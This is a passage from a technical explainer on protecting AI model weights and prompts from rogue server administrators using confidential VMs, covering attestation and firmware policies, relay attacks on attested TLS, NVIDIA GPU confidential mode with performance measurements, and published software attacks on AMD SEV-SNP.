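Suppose an administrator changes the serving program so that it copies the weights to a network drive. If the launch measurement covers the program, the hardware produces a different hash and the verifier refuses the request, even if the file name and version label are unchanged. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes tests on an Intel system with altered programs that kept their original identifier and with altered boot parameters. In that design, a workload's name only selects which policy applies, and the measurements must still match that policy.

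However, the policy has to be complete, because an attacker who finds a gap in it doesn't need to break the processor. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems, whose product Contrast runs containers in CVMs, published an advisory that the policies its tool generated did not detect every substituted image. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working document submitted to the internet standards body IETF, lists the advisory's severity as 9.0 to 10.0 out of 10.

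Both vendors let a host start a CVM in a debug mode, in which the hypervisor can get the decrypted contents of private memory from the PSP or the TDX module. Developers need this mode to investigate crashes. But an administrator who turned it on for a production CVM could read the weights through an official interface once they arrived.

The launch measurement is the same with debugging on or off because the image is the same, so a verifier that compares only the measurement would release the key even with debugging on. The debug setting is elsewhere in the signed report, among the guest policy flags on AMD and the trust domain's attributes on Intel. The administrator can't turn debugging on later without restarting the CVM, which then has to request the key again.

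Verifiers also have bugs. Cocos AI disclosed in August 2026 that on AMD hardware its software could accept a report in which the field for D was empty or missing. Without checking that field, nothing connects the report to the machine that presents it. The verifier is ordinary software, and it belongs in the TCB along with the processor's firmware.

### Minimum firmware versions

When AMD or Intel fixes a flaw in the processor's firmware, the old version still works. Suppose version 9 fixes a flaw that lets a hypervisor read private memory. An administrator who wants the weights can leave version 8 in place or, where the hardware permits it, reinstall it. The server then produces a report with a valid signature that correctly gives the version as 8. If the release policy accepts version 8, the service sends the key to a machine whose private memory the administrator can read through the hypervisor.

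An attacker can therefore keep using a patched flaw until the verifier rejects the old version. That happens only when somebody raises the minimum version in the policy, which may be months after the vendor published the fix and weeks after the operations team reported installing it.

According to Sardar and colleagues, AMD's firmware derives the VCEK, the key that signs attestation reports, from secrets unique to the chip and from the TCB version, so each firmware level on each chip has its own key. AMD designed the derivation so that old firmware can't work out the key for a newer level. An attacker who steals a key through a flaw in version 8 can forge reports for version 8 but not for version 9. Raising the minimum version to 9 therefore excludes both the vulnerable servers and the forged reports. Intel's certificates also include the processor's security level, and Intel publishes data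 that lets verifiers recognise levels with known flaws.

Once operators raise the minimum firmware version, any server still on the old firmware will fail to get the key at its next restart. They therefore tend to update every machine before changing the policy, and the old version remains acceptable until then. A site with a few dozen inference servers could finish the updates and change the policy in a day or two. A site that has to schedule downtime around a busy service may need much longer, and a rogue administrator on the update team can prolong the delay.

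A new minimum also doesn't affect keys already released. A CVM that started before the change keeps its weights until somebody shuts it down. If an attacker has copied the weight key, the owner has to encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the attacker can still decrypt the old encrypted file if they kept it.

### What a launch measurement leaves out

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust relationships in CVMs, describes attestation as a way for an owner to check the initial state of a workload. In many deployments, that state includes only the guest's start-up firmware, because the host loads nothing else before the measurement is final. The firmware then loads a boot loader, which loads a kernel, which mounts a disk holding the libraries and the serving program. A launch measurement of the firmware alone would be the same whichever kernel was loaded.

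Measured boot extends the record to the later stages. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register:

new value = H(old value ∥ hash of the next stage)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a tampered kernel can't erase the record of its own loading. The final value depends on every stage and the order in which the stages loaded. The guest also keeps a log of what it loaded, and the verifier recalculates the value from this log and checks whether it matches the one in the report.

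Each TDX trust domain has four runtime measurement registers, which the TDX module maintains. SEV-SNP systems usually use a virtual TPM instead, a software version of the security chip that records boot measurements in ordinary computers. ANSSI warns that cloud providers typically supply both the virtual TPM and the early boot firmware, beyond the customer's control, and that the attestation report may not cover every layer. In an owner-operated facility, the platform team has the provider's role. A rogue administrator who can replace the virtual TPM can make it record whatever values the policy requires, so the launch measurement has to include the virtual TPM.

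If files that change often, such as model configurations, were measured directly, every update would require a new expected measurement. Signed images avoid this because the measured part of the system contains a public key and loads only files with a matching signature. The build team can then publish a new file without changing the release policy. An old signed file still has a valid signature, so the loader needs its own minimum version to keep out a release with a known bug. RAND's guidance on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise, calls for code in the TEE to be specified in advance, audited and signed.

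Attestation doesn't help if approved software mishandles what the host gives it. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* lists two examples in which the measurements would still have been correct. In one, the host could present the guest with a disk volume that looked encrypted but used a key the attacker knew. The volume format didn't authenticate its metadata, so the guest opened the disk without an error and wrote secrets to it. In the other, the default log setting caused a component to write the workload's secret into logs outside the CVM.

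An operator can also enter the machine after it has passed every check. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many sites use to manage containers, can open a command line inside a running CVM as its root user. Their system, EnclaveX, uses a measured kernel module to hash the AI application when it starts, and a separate service releases the key to the application only if the hash is approved. EnclaveX also turns off the guest kernel's memory-dump functions. This limits what the Kubernetes administrator can do, but it relies on the guest kernel, and an intruder who takes over that kernel can read the application's memory.

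### A genuine report on the wrong connection

Besides using the attestation report to deliver a key, many systems use it to protect a live connection, so that a user's program can check that its prompts go to a CVM, or a release service can check where it is sending the weight key. These systems use attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange messages to agree on encryption keys. Intra-handshake attestation includes the report in that exchange.

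In 2026 a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden published two kinds of attack on this arrangement. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes one of them, diversion, which exploits designs that replace the server's ordinary certificate with the attestation report. The report identifies the software but doesn't include the server's name. A client that asked for one server can therefore end up at another that runs the same software, possibly in a different data centre (Usama and Peg, 2026). If the attacker has physically tampered with that second machine, the client gets no warning.

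Relay attacks are the subject of a later paper by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet. In the simplest case the attacker controls the network path and a machine of their own:

1. The client opens a connection and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker answers the client and forwards the nonce to a genuine CVM.
3. The CVM returns a valid report containing the nonce, and the attacker passes it to the client.
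4. The client checks the report, accepts it, and encrypts its data to the attacker's machine.

A rogue administrator who runs the host and its network is already in the right place to do this.

Designers try to prevent relay attacks by putting a value from the connection into the report. The group used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, to test four such values separately: the client's TLS nonce, a nonce sent specially for attestation, the early exporter (calculated from the client's opening message), and the server's public key. They also tested three combinations of the last three values, and found a relay attack in each of the seven cases.

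They tested whether a client accepts a report only on a connection with the same secret as the one on which the CVM issued it. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) defines three levels of this property, depending on which secret must match. Level 1 uses the secret the two sides first agree on, level 2 the key for the client's later handshake messages, and level 3 the key for the client's application data, such as a prompt. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that no existing implementation reaches even level 1.

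This is partly because the CVM issues its report during the handshake, before the key for application data exists, so the report can't refer to that key. Sardar concludes that intra-handshake attestation can reach level 2 at best.

#### How serious the flaw is

The seven methods differ in how easy they are to attack. When the report contains only nonces, an attacker only has to relay messages. When it contains the server's public key, the attacker also has to obtain the matching private key, which the CVM is supposed to keep in protected memory. The *Bilateral Protection* paper relies on that key staying private. A report forwarded to a server with a different key fails its check, and an attacker who passes along the encrypted traffic learns nothing, because the keys stay in the trust domain.

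The official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, concerns Cocos AI and gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, or "high". *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that a relay attacker must first extract the private key from the CVM, through physical access, a side channel or a transient execution attack (one that exploits work the processor does in advance and then discards). The attacker must also act quickly, because Cocos AI generates a new key for every connection.

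Sardar and colleagues also mention systems where another party supplies the private key or the guest generates a predictable one. They cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make an instruction return poor random numbers while signalling success. AMD's firmware copies the guest's data into the report without interpreting it, so a valid report can contain a public key whose private key an attacker can guess.

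Sardar and colleagues also compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because the 7.5 score is based on an attacker who can already extract a key, and some of the physical attacks in their list have no score. Vendors treat such attacks as out of scope and issued no CVE for them.

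#### Affected products and repairs

The September 2026 draft by Sardar and colleagues describes the state of each implementation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

| Product | What the report was tied to | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Attestation nonce and public key | Acknowledged the flaw in February 2026; no patch when the CVE appeared in March; two further critical advisories in August |
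| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Attestation nonce and public key | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable according to the draft |
| Meta Private Processing | At first the TLS nonce alone; an updated specification uses an attestation nonce and public key | Still vulnerable according to the draft |
| Confidential Computing Consortium proof of concept | Attestation nonce and public key | Archived in July |
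| Privasys | Nothing that bound it to the TLS session, in the affected mode | Archived two of its implementations in September and moved them to attestation after the handshake |

A later entry reproduced by CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists Cocos AI versions before 0.9.0 as affected, which suggests a change in that release. The people who found the flaws wrote the draft, so its verdict on Contrast and Meta is one side's assessment. But Sardar lists Meta, Cocos AI and Edgeless among those who acknowledged the basic finding. Meta had also paid the security firm Trail of Bits for an extensive review, which did not use formal methods and missed the relay attack.

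Sardar prefers to fix this by attesting after the handshake. The client opens an ordinary TLS connection, asks for a report tied to the finished connection, and sends nothing sensitive until it has checked the report. He knows of no attacks on this approach, though that doesn't prove none exist. It requires no change to TLS, but the application has to handle an extra exchange and delay sending its data. For attestation inside the handshake, the group proposes tying the report to the message in which the server proves its identity, which would reach level 2.

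*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another repair, called TLSLatch. It puts a hash of the server's temporary public value for the current connection in the report, and the client compares that hash with the value it received. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a shared secret can prevent relaying, but this value is visible to anyone on the network. TLSLatch addresses this by attesting a value only if it belongs to a live connection that ends inside the CVM, so its security depends on that check being correct.

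Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, blames the protocol, not the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but Sardar's group also assumes that the hardware is sound. Van Lare recommends attesting each CVM first, giving it a secret, and using that secret to authenticate later connections. An impostor without the secret can't complete the connection. This only works if the secret reaches the right machine, so the sender has to encrypt it with the public key in the attestation report.

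The start-up sequence for the weights encrypts the weight key so that only the CVM that produced the attestation report can decrypt it, unless that CVM's private key has leaked. An administrator who relays the report to another machine therefore receives a key that the other machine can't decrypt. This protection is missing if the release service checks the report but then sends the weight key unwrapped over the same TLS connection. A user's prompt also lacks it, because normally only the connection protects the prompt.

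## How is the protection extended to the GPU, and how much speed does it cost?

Once the release service has sent the weight key, the CVM decrypts the weights in its private memory. But a large model runs on GPUs, which have their own memory that neither SEV-SNP nor TDX protects. On an ordinary server, the host can access a GPU's registers and memory over PCIe, the link between the processor and its expansion cards. An administrator who can't read the CVM's memory could still read the weights once they reach the GPU.

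The weights are also exposed on their way to the GPU. SEV-SNP and TDX normally let a device access only the memory pages that the CVM shares with the host. An ordinary GPU can't decrypt data in those pages, so the CVM would have to put the weights there as plaintext, and the hypervisor could copy them.

NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs through a confidential mode, which it introduced with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and kept in Blackwell (B200 and B300). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists TDX as required on Intel processors. On AMD processors, it lists SEV as required and SEV-SNP as recommended. But SEV-SNP is essential against a rogue administrator, because plain SEV doesn't protect against a malicious hypervisor.

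### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

The start-up sequence has five steps:

1. The host's administrator turns on confidential mode and restarts the GPU.
2. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Hardware firewalls then block the host from most of the GPU's registers and from a protected region of its memory.
3. The GPU driver, which runs inside the CVM, and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret session key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a connection that others can read.
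4. A verifier checks an attestation report from the GPU.
5. Programs in the CVM can start using the GPU.

The session in step 3 follows SPDM, an industry standard for secure communication between a computer's components. Before the CVM shuts down, the driver and firmware clear the GPU's state so that the next user can't recover anything.

The GPU's attestation doesn't depend on AMD or Intel. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private key that the company fuses into each chip during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. Schambach and colleagues explain that the GPU derives a separate attestation key each time it starts and certifies it with the built-in key. The verifier checks the GPU's report much as it checks a CVM's. It follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them, and compares the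 measurements with reference values for that driver and firmware version. The revocation list and reference values come from NVIDIA's online services, so a facility without an internet connection has to bring in copies another way.

A rogue administrator controls step 1 and could leave confidential mode off or attach an older card. The CVM's launch measurement wouldn't show this, because it covers the CVM's software but not the GPU. The release service should therefore require valid reports from both the CVM and the GPU before it sends the weight key, as EnclaveX does.

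Schambach and colleagues measured an average attestation time of 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts for a TDX machine and an H200 together. The verifier ran on the same server, which removed network delay. It also skipped some GPU measurements it didn't recognise and one check that didn't work on their pre-production Intel system, so a complete check might take longer. Attestation normally happens once per start and doesn't slow individual requests.

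Confidential mode also blocks some of the ways administrators normally manage a card. Servers have a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets technicians control the machine remotely even when its operating system is down. In confidential mode, the controller can read only general information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, because the counters could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so a production GPU shouldn't run in it.

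Much of this is hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic analysis of the system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

### Bounce buffers

All data between the CVM and the GPU passes through bounce buffers, areas of shared memory that hold only encrypted data. To load a block of weights, the driver encrypts it inside the CVM with the session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Answers return to the CVM by the reverse process.

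The cipher is AES-GCM, which adds an authentication tag to every message. It also uses a counter that changes with each message, so the same weights produce different ciphertext each time. The driver and the GPU each keep their own count. If an administrator alters a message, the tag won't match. If they resend an old message, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has moved on.

This protects the link against replayed messages, whereas the processors' memory encryption does not protect memory against replayed data. Replay protection is much easier to provide on the link because messages arrive in order, so one counter can cover the whole sequence. An administrator can still block or corrupt the traffic, but this only stops the service.

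### What is encrypted on Hopper and Blackwell

The published descriptions disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a comparison of CPU and GPU protection, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) say that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but Blackwell's B100 does. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list memory encryption for either generation. They describe protected memory that outsiders can't access, and mention only in passing that the hypervisor can't reach the keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

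An owner should therefore assume that the weights sit in GPU memory as plaintext behind access controls. These controls are enough to stop a hypervisor, as long as the firewalls work. The memory is also harder to access physically than ordinary memory modules, because the GPU's memory chips are in the same package as its processor and there is no slot for an interposer.

The generations differ more clearly in how they treat NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, because only Blackwell encrypts its traffic. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, one CVM receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them, and the GPUs exchange data over NVLink unencrypted. No other virtual machine uses these connections, but somebody who managed to tap them could read the traffic. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues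 say that confidential H100s have to communicate through the host, but NVIDIA describes the eight-GPU mode differently.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access controls; no encryption according to Chrapek and colleagues | Access controls; sources disagree about encryption |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
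| GPUs per CVM | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area beyond a single server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

NVIDIA's stated goals include stopping interposers on PCIe or on the server's main memory from leaking data. The encrypted link addresses the PCIe risk, but main memory still has only the partial protection that AMD or Intel provides.

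### Direct trusted device access

Bounce buffers require the processor to encrypt everything in software and make an extra copy. Two newer standards remove both steps. TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a CVM check a device and then accept it as trusted. The processor then lets the device read and write the CVM's private memory directly. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic in the PCIe hardware.

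The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support these standards. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the method in one place as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors and in another as a future option. In 2026 Schambach and colleagues reported that NVIDIA didn't yet support it, and Asad and Grunseid said the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet available for their system.

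Direct access would mainly help workloads that move a lot of data. It could also restore transfers straight from a network card to GPU memory, which confidential mode currently blocks. Systems that use separate servers to read prompts and to generate answers depend on such transfers to send the key-value cache between them. Without direct access, the cache has to go through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows inference.

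### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which a TEE on the CPU controls an accelerator that has no confidential mode. Hardware can let only the TEE access the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for it, or the designers can treat the entire virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the weights and prompts travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The approach also requires other means of isolating the accelerator's memory and disabling its debugging features.

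On a server with SEV-SNP or TDX, the hypervisor could also read the plaintext in the shared pages. An organisation with NVIDIA A100 cards, which predate confidential mode, can't protect its weights just by running the serving program in a CVM.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter design, in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and the CPU just forwards ciphertext, so the host wouldn't need a TEE. NVIDIA's system needs one because the driver in the CVM handles the data as plaintext before encrypting it for the GPU. Anyone who breaks SEV-SNP or TDX can therefore take the weights even if the GPU is secure.

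A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single Intel processor under TDX. Throughput was 5.5–10.7% lower than on the same processor without virtualisation. The loss rose to 12–24% when the work was spread over two processors. A 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which the researchers consider too slow for someone reading the output.

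### What the measurements found

The table compares confidential mode with ordinary mode on the same type of GPU. Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second, and time to first token is how long a user waits for the answer to begin. "Concurrent" is the number of requests in progress at once.

The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-7B come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). SGLang, which appears in several rows, is an open-source serving program like vLLM.

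| Study | Hardware and host | Model and load | Throughput loss | Increase in time to first token | Model loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | 21.8% | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | 27.8% | Not measured |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL, AMD EPYC | Llama 2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Not reported | Not measured |
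| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 NVL, TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1–64 | About 26–39% | 11.2–38.3%, for batches of 1 | Not measured |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 concurrent | 34.4–38.9% | 58%, at 64 concurrent | CPU-to-GPU copying at 3.5 GB/s instead of 51.6 |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX, standard SGLang | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 16–64 concurrent | 1.7–2.8% | 2–8% | As above |
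| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX, modified SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 concurrent | Under 1% | Not reported | As above |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, TDX, modified SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 concurrent, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% | Not reported | As above |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, TDX, modified SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 concurrent | 1.0–7.5% | Not reported | Not measured |

Some of these percentages differ from those in the papers because researchers calculate the loss in different ways. Mistral-7B produced 1,459 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 1,239 in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues divide the difference by the confidential speed and report 17.7%, while dividing by the ordinary speed gives a loss of 15.0%. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 35.0% with batches of 64, and a 35.2% increase in the time between tokens. If tokens take 35%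 longer, throughput falls by about 26%, so they probably divided by the confidential speed too. The table's range for their study is based on that assumption.

The 21.8% increase in waiting time that Wang and colleagues reported reflects how much faster the queue grew when throughput fell. From their figures, the H100 completed about 1.5 answers per second, each about 1,000 tokens long, while ten new requests arrived every second. Users waited nearly five minutes for the first token, almost entirely because of the queue. The increase could be quite different on a server that keeps up with its requests. In the Nemotron test, which had no more than 64 requests in progress, it was 2–8%.

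Companies that sell confidential computing produced several of these results. NVIDIA claims that confidential mode delivers 98% of ordinary performance, but its own results show a loss of more than 2% in 12 of 14 tests. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, also tested the B300, along with a smaller Blackwell card, and found losses of 13–27%.

#### The gap for SEV-SNP

None of these studies names SEV-SNP as the protection on its host. The closest is the H100 test by Chrapek and colleagues, which ran on a confidential virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD EPYC processor. They compared it with a similar non-confidential Azure machine, so they couldn't keep the physical server constant.

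NVIDIA supports confidential GPUs on SEV-SNP hosts, and the bounce buffers work as they do with TDX. Chrapek and colleagues also cite earlier benchmarks in which AMD's and Intel's protections had similar overheads. An organisation buying AMD servers should still test its own model, particularly if the serving program relies heavily on the CPU.

### Why the cost varies so much

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from communication between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs.

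#### Sending work to the GPU

A model generates an answer in steps, each of which adds one token to every answer in the batch. During a step, the processor may send the GPU many separate instructions to start a calculation, known as launches. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it has to pass through an encrypted channel. The fraction of throughput lost to this delay is approximately:

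loss = n × d ÷ (t + n × d)

Here n is the number of launches per step, d is the extra delay per launch (about 12 microseconds) and t is the normal length of a step. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM with a batch of eight, each step had about 185 launches and normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The extra delay totaled about 2.2 milliseconds per step, which gives a predicted loss of 33%, the same as the measured loss. If the step had normally taken 20 milliseconds, because of a larger batch or model, the same delay would have caused a 10% loss.

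Software can avoid most of these launches by recording a sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph by NVIDIA, and starting it with one instruction. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. With the whole step recorded as one graph, it took only 4% longer. Real serving programs usually can't record an entire step, so they save less.

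#### Copying each token back

After each step, the processor also has to copy the new tokens from the GPU. SGLang normally does this while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. This caused most of the 34–39% loss with Qwen3-8B. Nemotron-3-Super lost only 2–3% because its design already prevents the copy from overlapping with the next step.

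Asad and Grunseid made three changes to the software:

- A separate worker thread copies the tokens, so the main program doesn't have to wait.
- The program no longer asks for pinned memory, a type of memory that normally speeds up copying but has no benefit in confidential mode.
- When SGLang chooses the fastest version of a calculation, it uses a different GPU clock, because confidential mode disables the usual timing function.

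With these changes, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1% for Qwen2.5-72B at up to 32 concurrent requests. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for Qwen3-8B, because each step takes longer on the larger model, so a fixed delay matters less. In another single-GPU test, though, the first change alone reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in ordinary mode. With some combinations of long prompts and long answers, the loss was still as high as 6.5%.

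Asad and Grunseid say the worker thread isn't yet standard in the main serving programs. An organisation that installs one of these programs without checking for it could lose a third of its capacity to a problem that software can fix.

#### Traffic between GPUs

When a model is spread across several GPUs, they have to exchange intermediate results. On the B200, encrypting the NVLink connections between GPUs reduces their bandwidth by roughly 10–18%. How much this slows an inference server depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for these exchanges, and software changes can't remove the encryption overhead.

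The protection slows processing the prompt more than generating the answer. The GPUs process all the prompt's tokens together and exchange a large amount of data at once, so the speed of NVLink limits them. While generating the answer, they exchange only a little data for each token and spend most of their time reading from their own memory, so the slower link makes less difference. A longer answer therefore spreads the delay from processing the prompt over more tokens.

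Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown with MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, on eight B200s. With 1,024-token prompts, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers, 10.1% for 512, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. Each figure came from a single run, and when they later repeated the 2,048-token test, the loss was 2.8–3.6%. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange.

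The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculations within each layer and must combine their results every time. When Asad and Grunseid used this method for the part of MiniMax-M2.7 that relates each token to the earlier ones, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When they ran a different model, Qwen3.5-397B, without it, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts lengthened.

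#### Moving large amounts of data

Long answers don't reduce the slowdown if the system keeps moving data between the processor and the GPU. Encryption for each GPU runs on a single processor core, and adding threads makes it slower. Asad and Grunseid report a copying speed of about 10 GB per second in most tests but 3.5 GB per second in one, and they don't explain the difference.

At those speeds, copying 150 GB of weights to a B200 would take 15 to 43 seconds, compared with 3 seconds in ordinary mode. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks, and reading the weights from disk may take longer than copying them anyway. But a server that switches between models throughout the day would have this delay at every switch.

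Offloading the key-value cache to main memory has the same problem. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode could more than double the time it takes to bring a cache back to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping the weights and cache on the GPU. This also leaves fewer places where an administrator might find a user's prompt, but it limits how many long conversations a server can hold.

A percentage from someone else's test is therefore of little use unless the GPU, serving software, batch size, and prompt and answer lengths are similar. On Blackwell with TDX alone, published losses range from almost nothing to 39%.

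### From lost throughput to extra GPUs

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction L, serving the same load takes 1 ÷ (1 − L) times as many GPUs. A 3% loss requires about 3% more GPUs, but a 39% loss requires about 64% more.

Suppose an organisation wants to run Qwen3-30B-A3B on H100s and has to produce 20,000 tokens per second at its busiest time. Wang and colleagues measured 993.8 tokens per second per GPU in ordinary mode and 820.3 in confidential mode:

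- ordinary mode: 20,000 ÷ 993.8 = 20.1, so 21 GPUs
- confidential mode: 20,000 ÷ 820.3 = 24.4, so 25 GPUs

The organisation needs four more GPUs, an increase of 19%. For similar systems, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% more capacity, then testing with real traffic.

An operator also has to consider how many requests each GPU can handle at once. In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum of 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress. In ordinary mode, the rate kept rising up to 40 in progress, where it reached 1.01. With 32 in progress, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 in ordinary mode. An operator who set the limit at 32 from tests in ordinary mode would therefore make users wait much longer at that limit after turning on the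 protection.

GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so a small loss of speed may require either no extra hardware or a whole extra server. In one set of tests on eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 produced 2,586 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 2,493 in confidential mode, a loss of 3.6%. At those speeds, an organisation whose busiest load is 20,000 tokens per second would need eight servers in ordinary mode and nine in confidential mode. If it had planned for 10% more than that load, it would need nine in either mode.

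## Can an administrator break in through software alone?

Researchers acting as a malicious host have broken into SEV-SNP virtual machines without physical access to the server. Between October 2025 and November 2026 they published at least eight such attacks. Over the same period Google and Intel disclosed several flaws in TDX, one of which would have exposed everything in a trust domain.

The attacks require control of the hypervisor, which a server administrator already has. Some also need a modified BIOS, which can be installed remotely. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, rewrote the BIOS flash chip through the baseboard management controller, a small computer used for remote maintenance. AMD's Platform Secure Boot, when configured, restricts a processor to BIOS code signed by the motherboard's manufacturer, but according to Shen and Qin, the vast majority of manufacturers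 leave it unconfigured.

### Faulty set-up of the RMP

When SEV-SNP starts, the PSP fills in the Reverse Map Table (RMP), AMD's record of who owns each page of memory. The table sits in ordinary main memory, and one of its own entries stops the hypervisor from rewriting it, so the table lacks this protection until that entry exists. The PSP also reaches main memory through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects an AMD chip's cores, memory and devices. Host software configures parts of that network. A group at ETH Zurich has published five attacks that each exploit one of these weaknesses.

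AMD assumed that nothing else could write to the table while the PSP was setting it up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that the ordinary processor cores could, and that a single eight-byte write compromised the whole table. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could then forge attestation values, turn on debugging, read and change a CVM's memory, and restore old register contents. The flaw affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the first three processor generations with SEV-SNP. AMD released fixes in October 2025, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025).

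Fabricked, which became public in April 2026, corrupted the same table in a different way. AMD relied on the BIOS to lock the settings that control where memory traffic goes, although it treats the BIOS as malicious in its threat model. Tom's Hardware explains that a malicious BIOS could leave out the locking step. The PSP's firmware didn't check for the lock, so the attacker could redirect the PSP's writes away from the real table. With control of the BIOS and hypervisor, the researchers could read CVM memory and forge attestation reports.

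The team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the problem as affecting some Zen 5 products, but lists firmware fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which cover all three generations, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. The fixes are dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025.

BreakFAST and Staleus require no change to the BIOS. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found in *BREAKFAST* that the hypervisor could change the addresses of devices inside the chip, such as the unit that manages power. This also redirected the PSP's memory accesses, and the researchers could make the PSP write values they had chosen. The attack works on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

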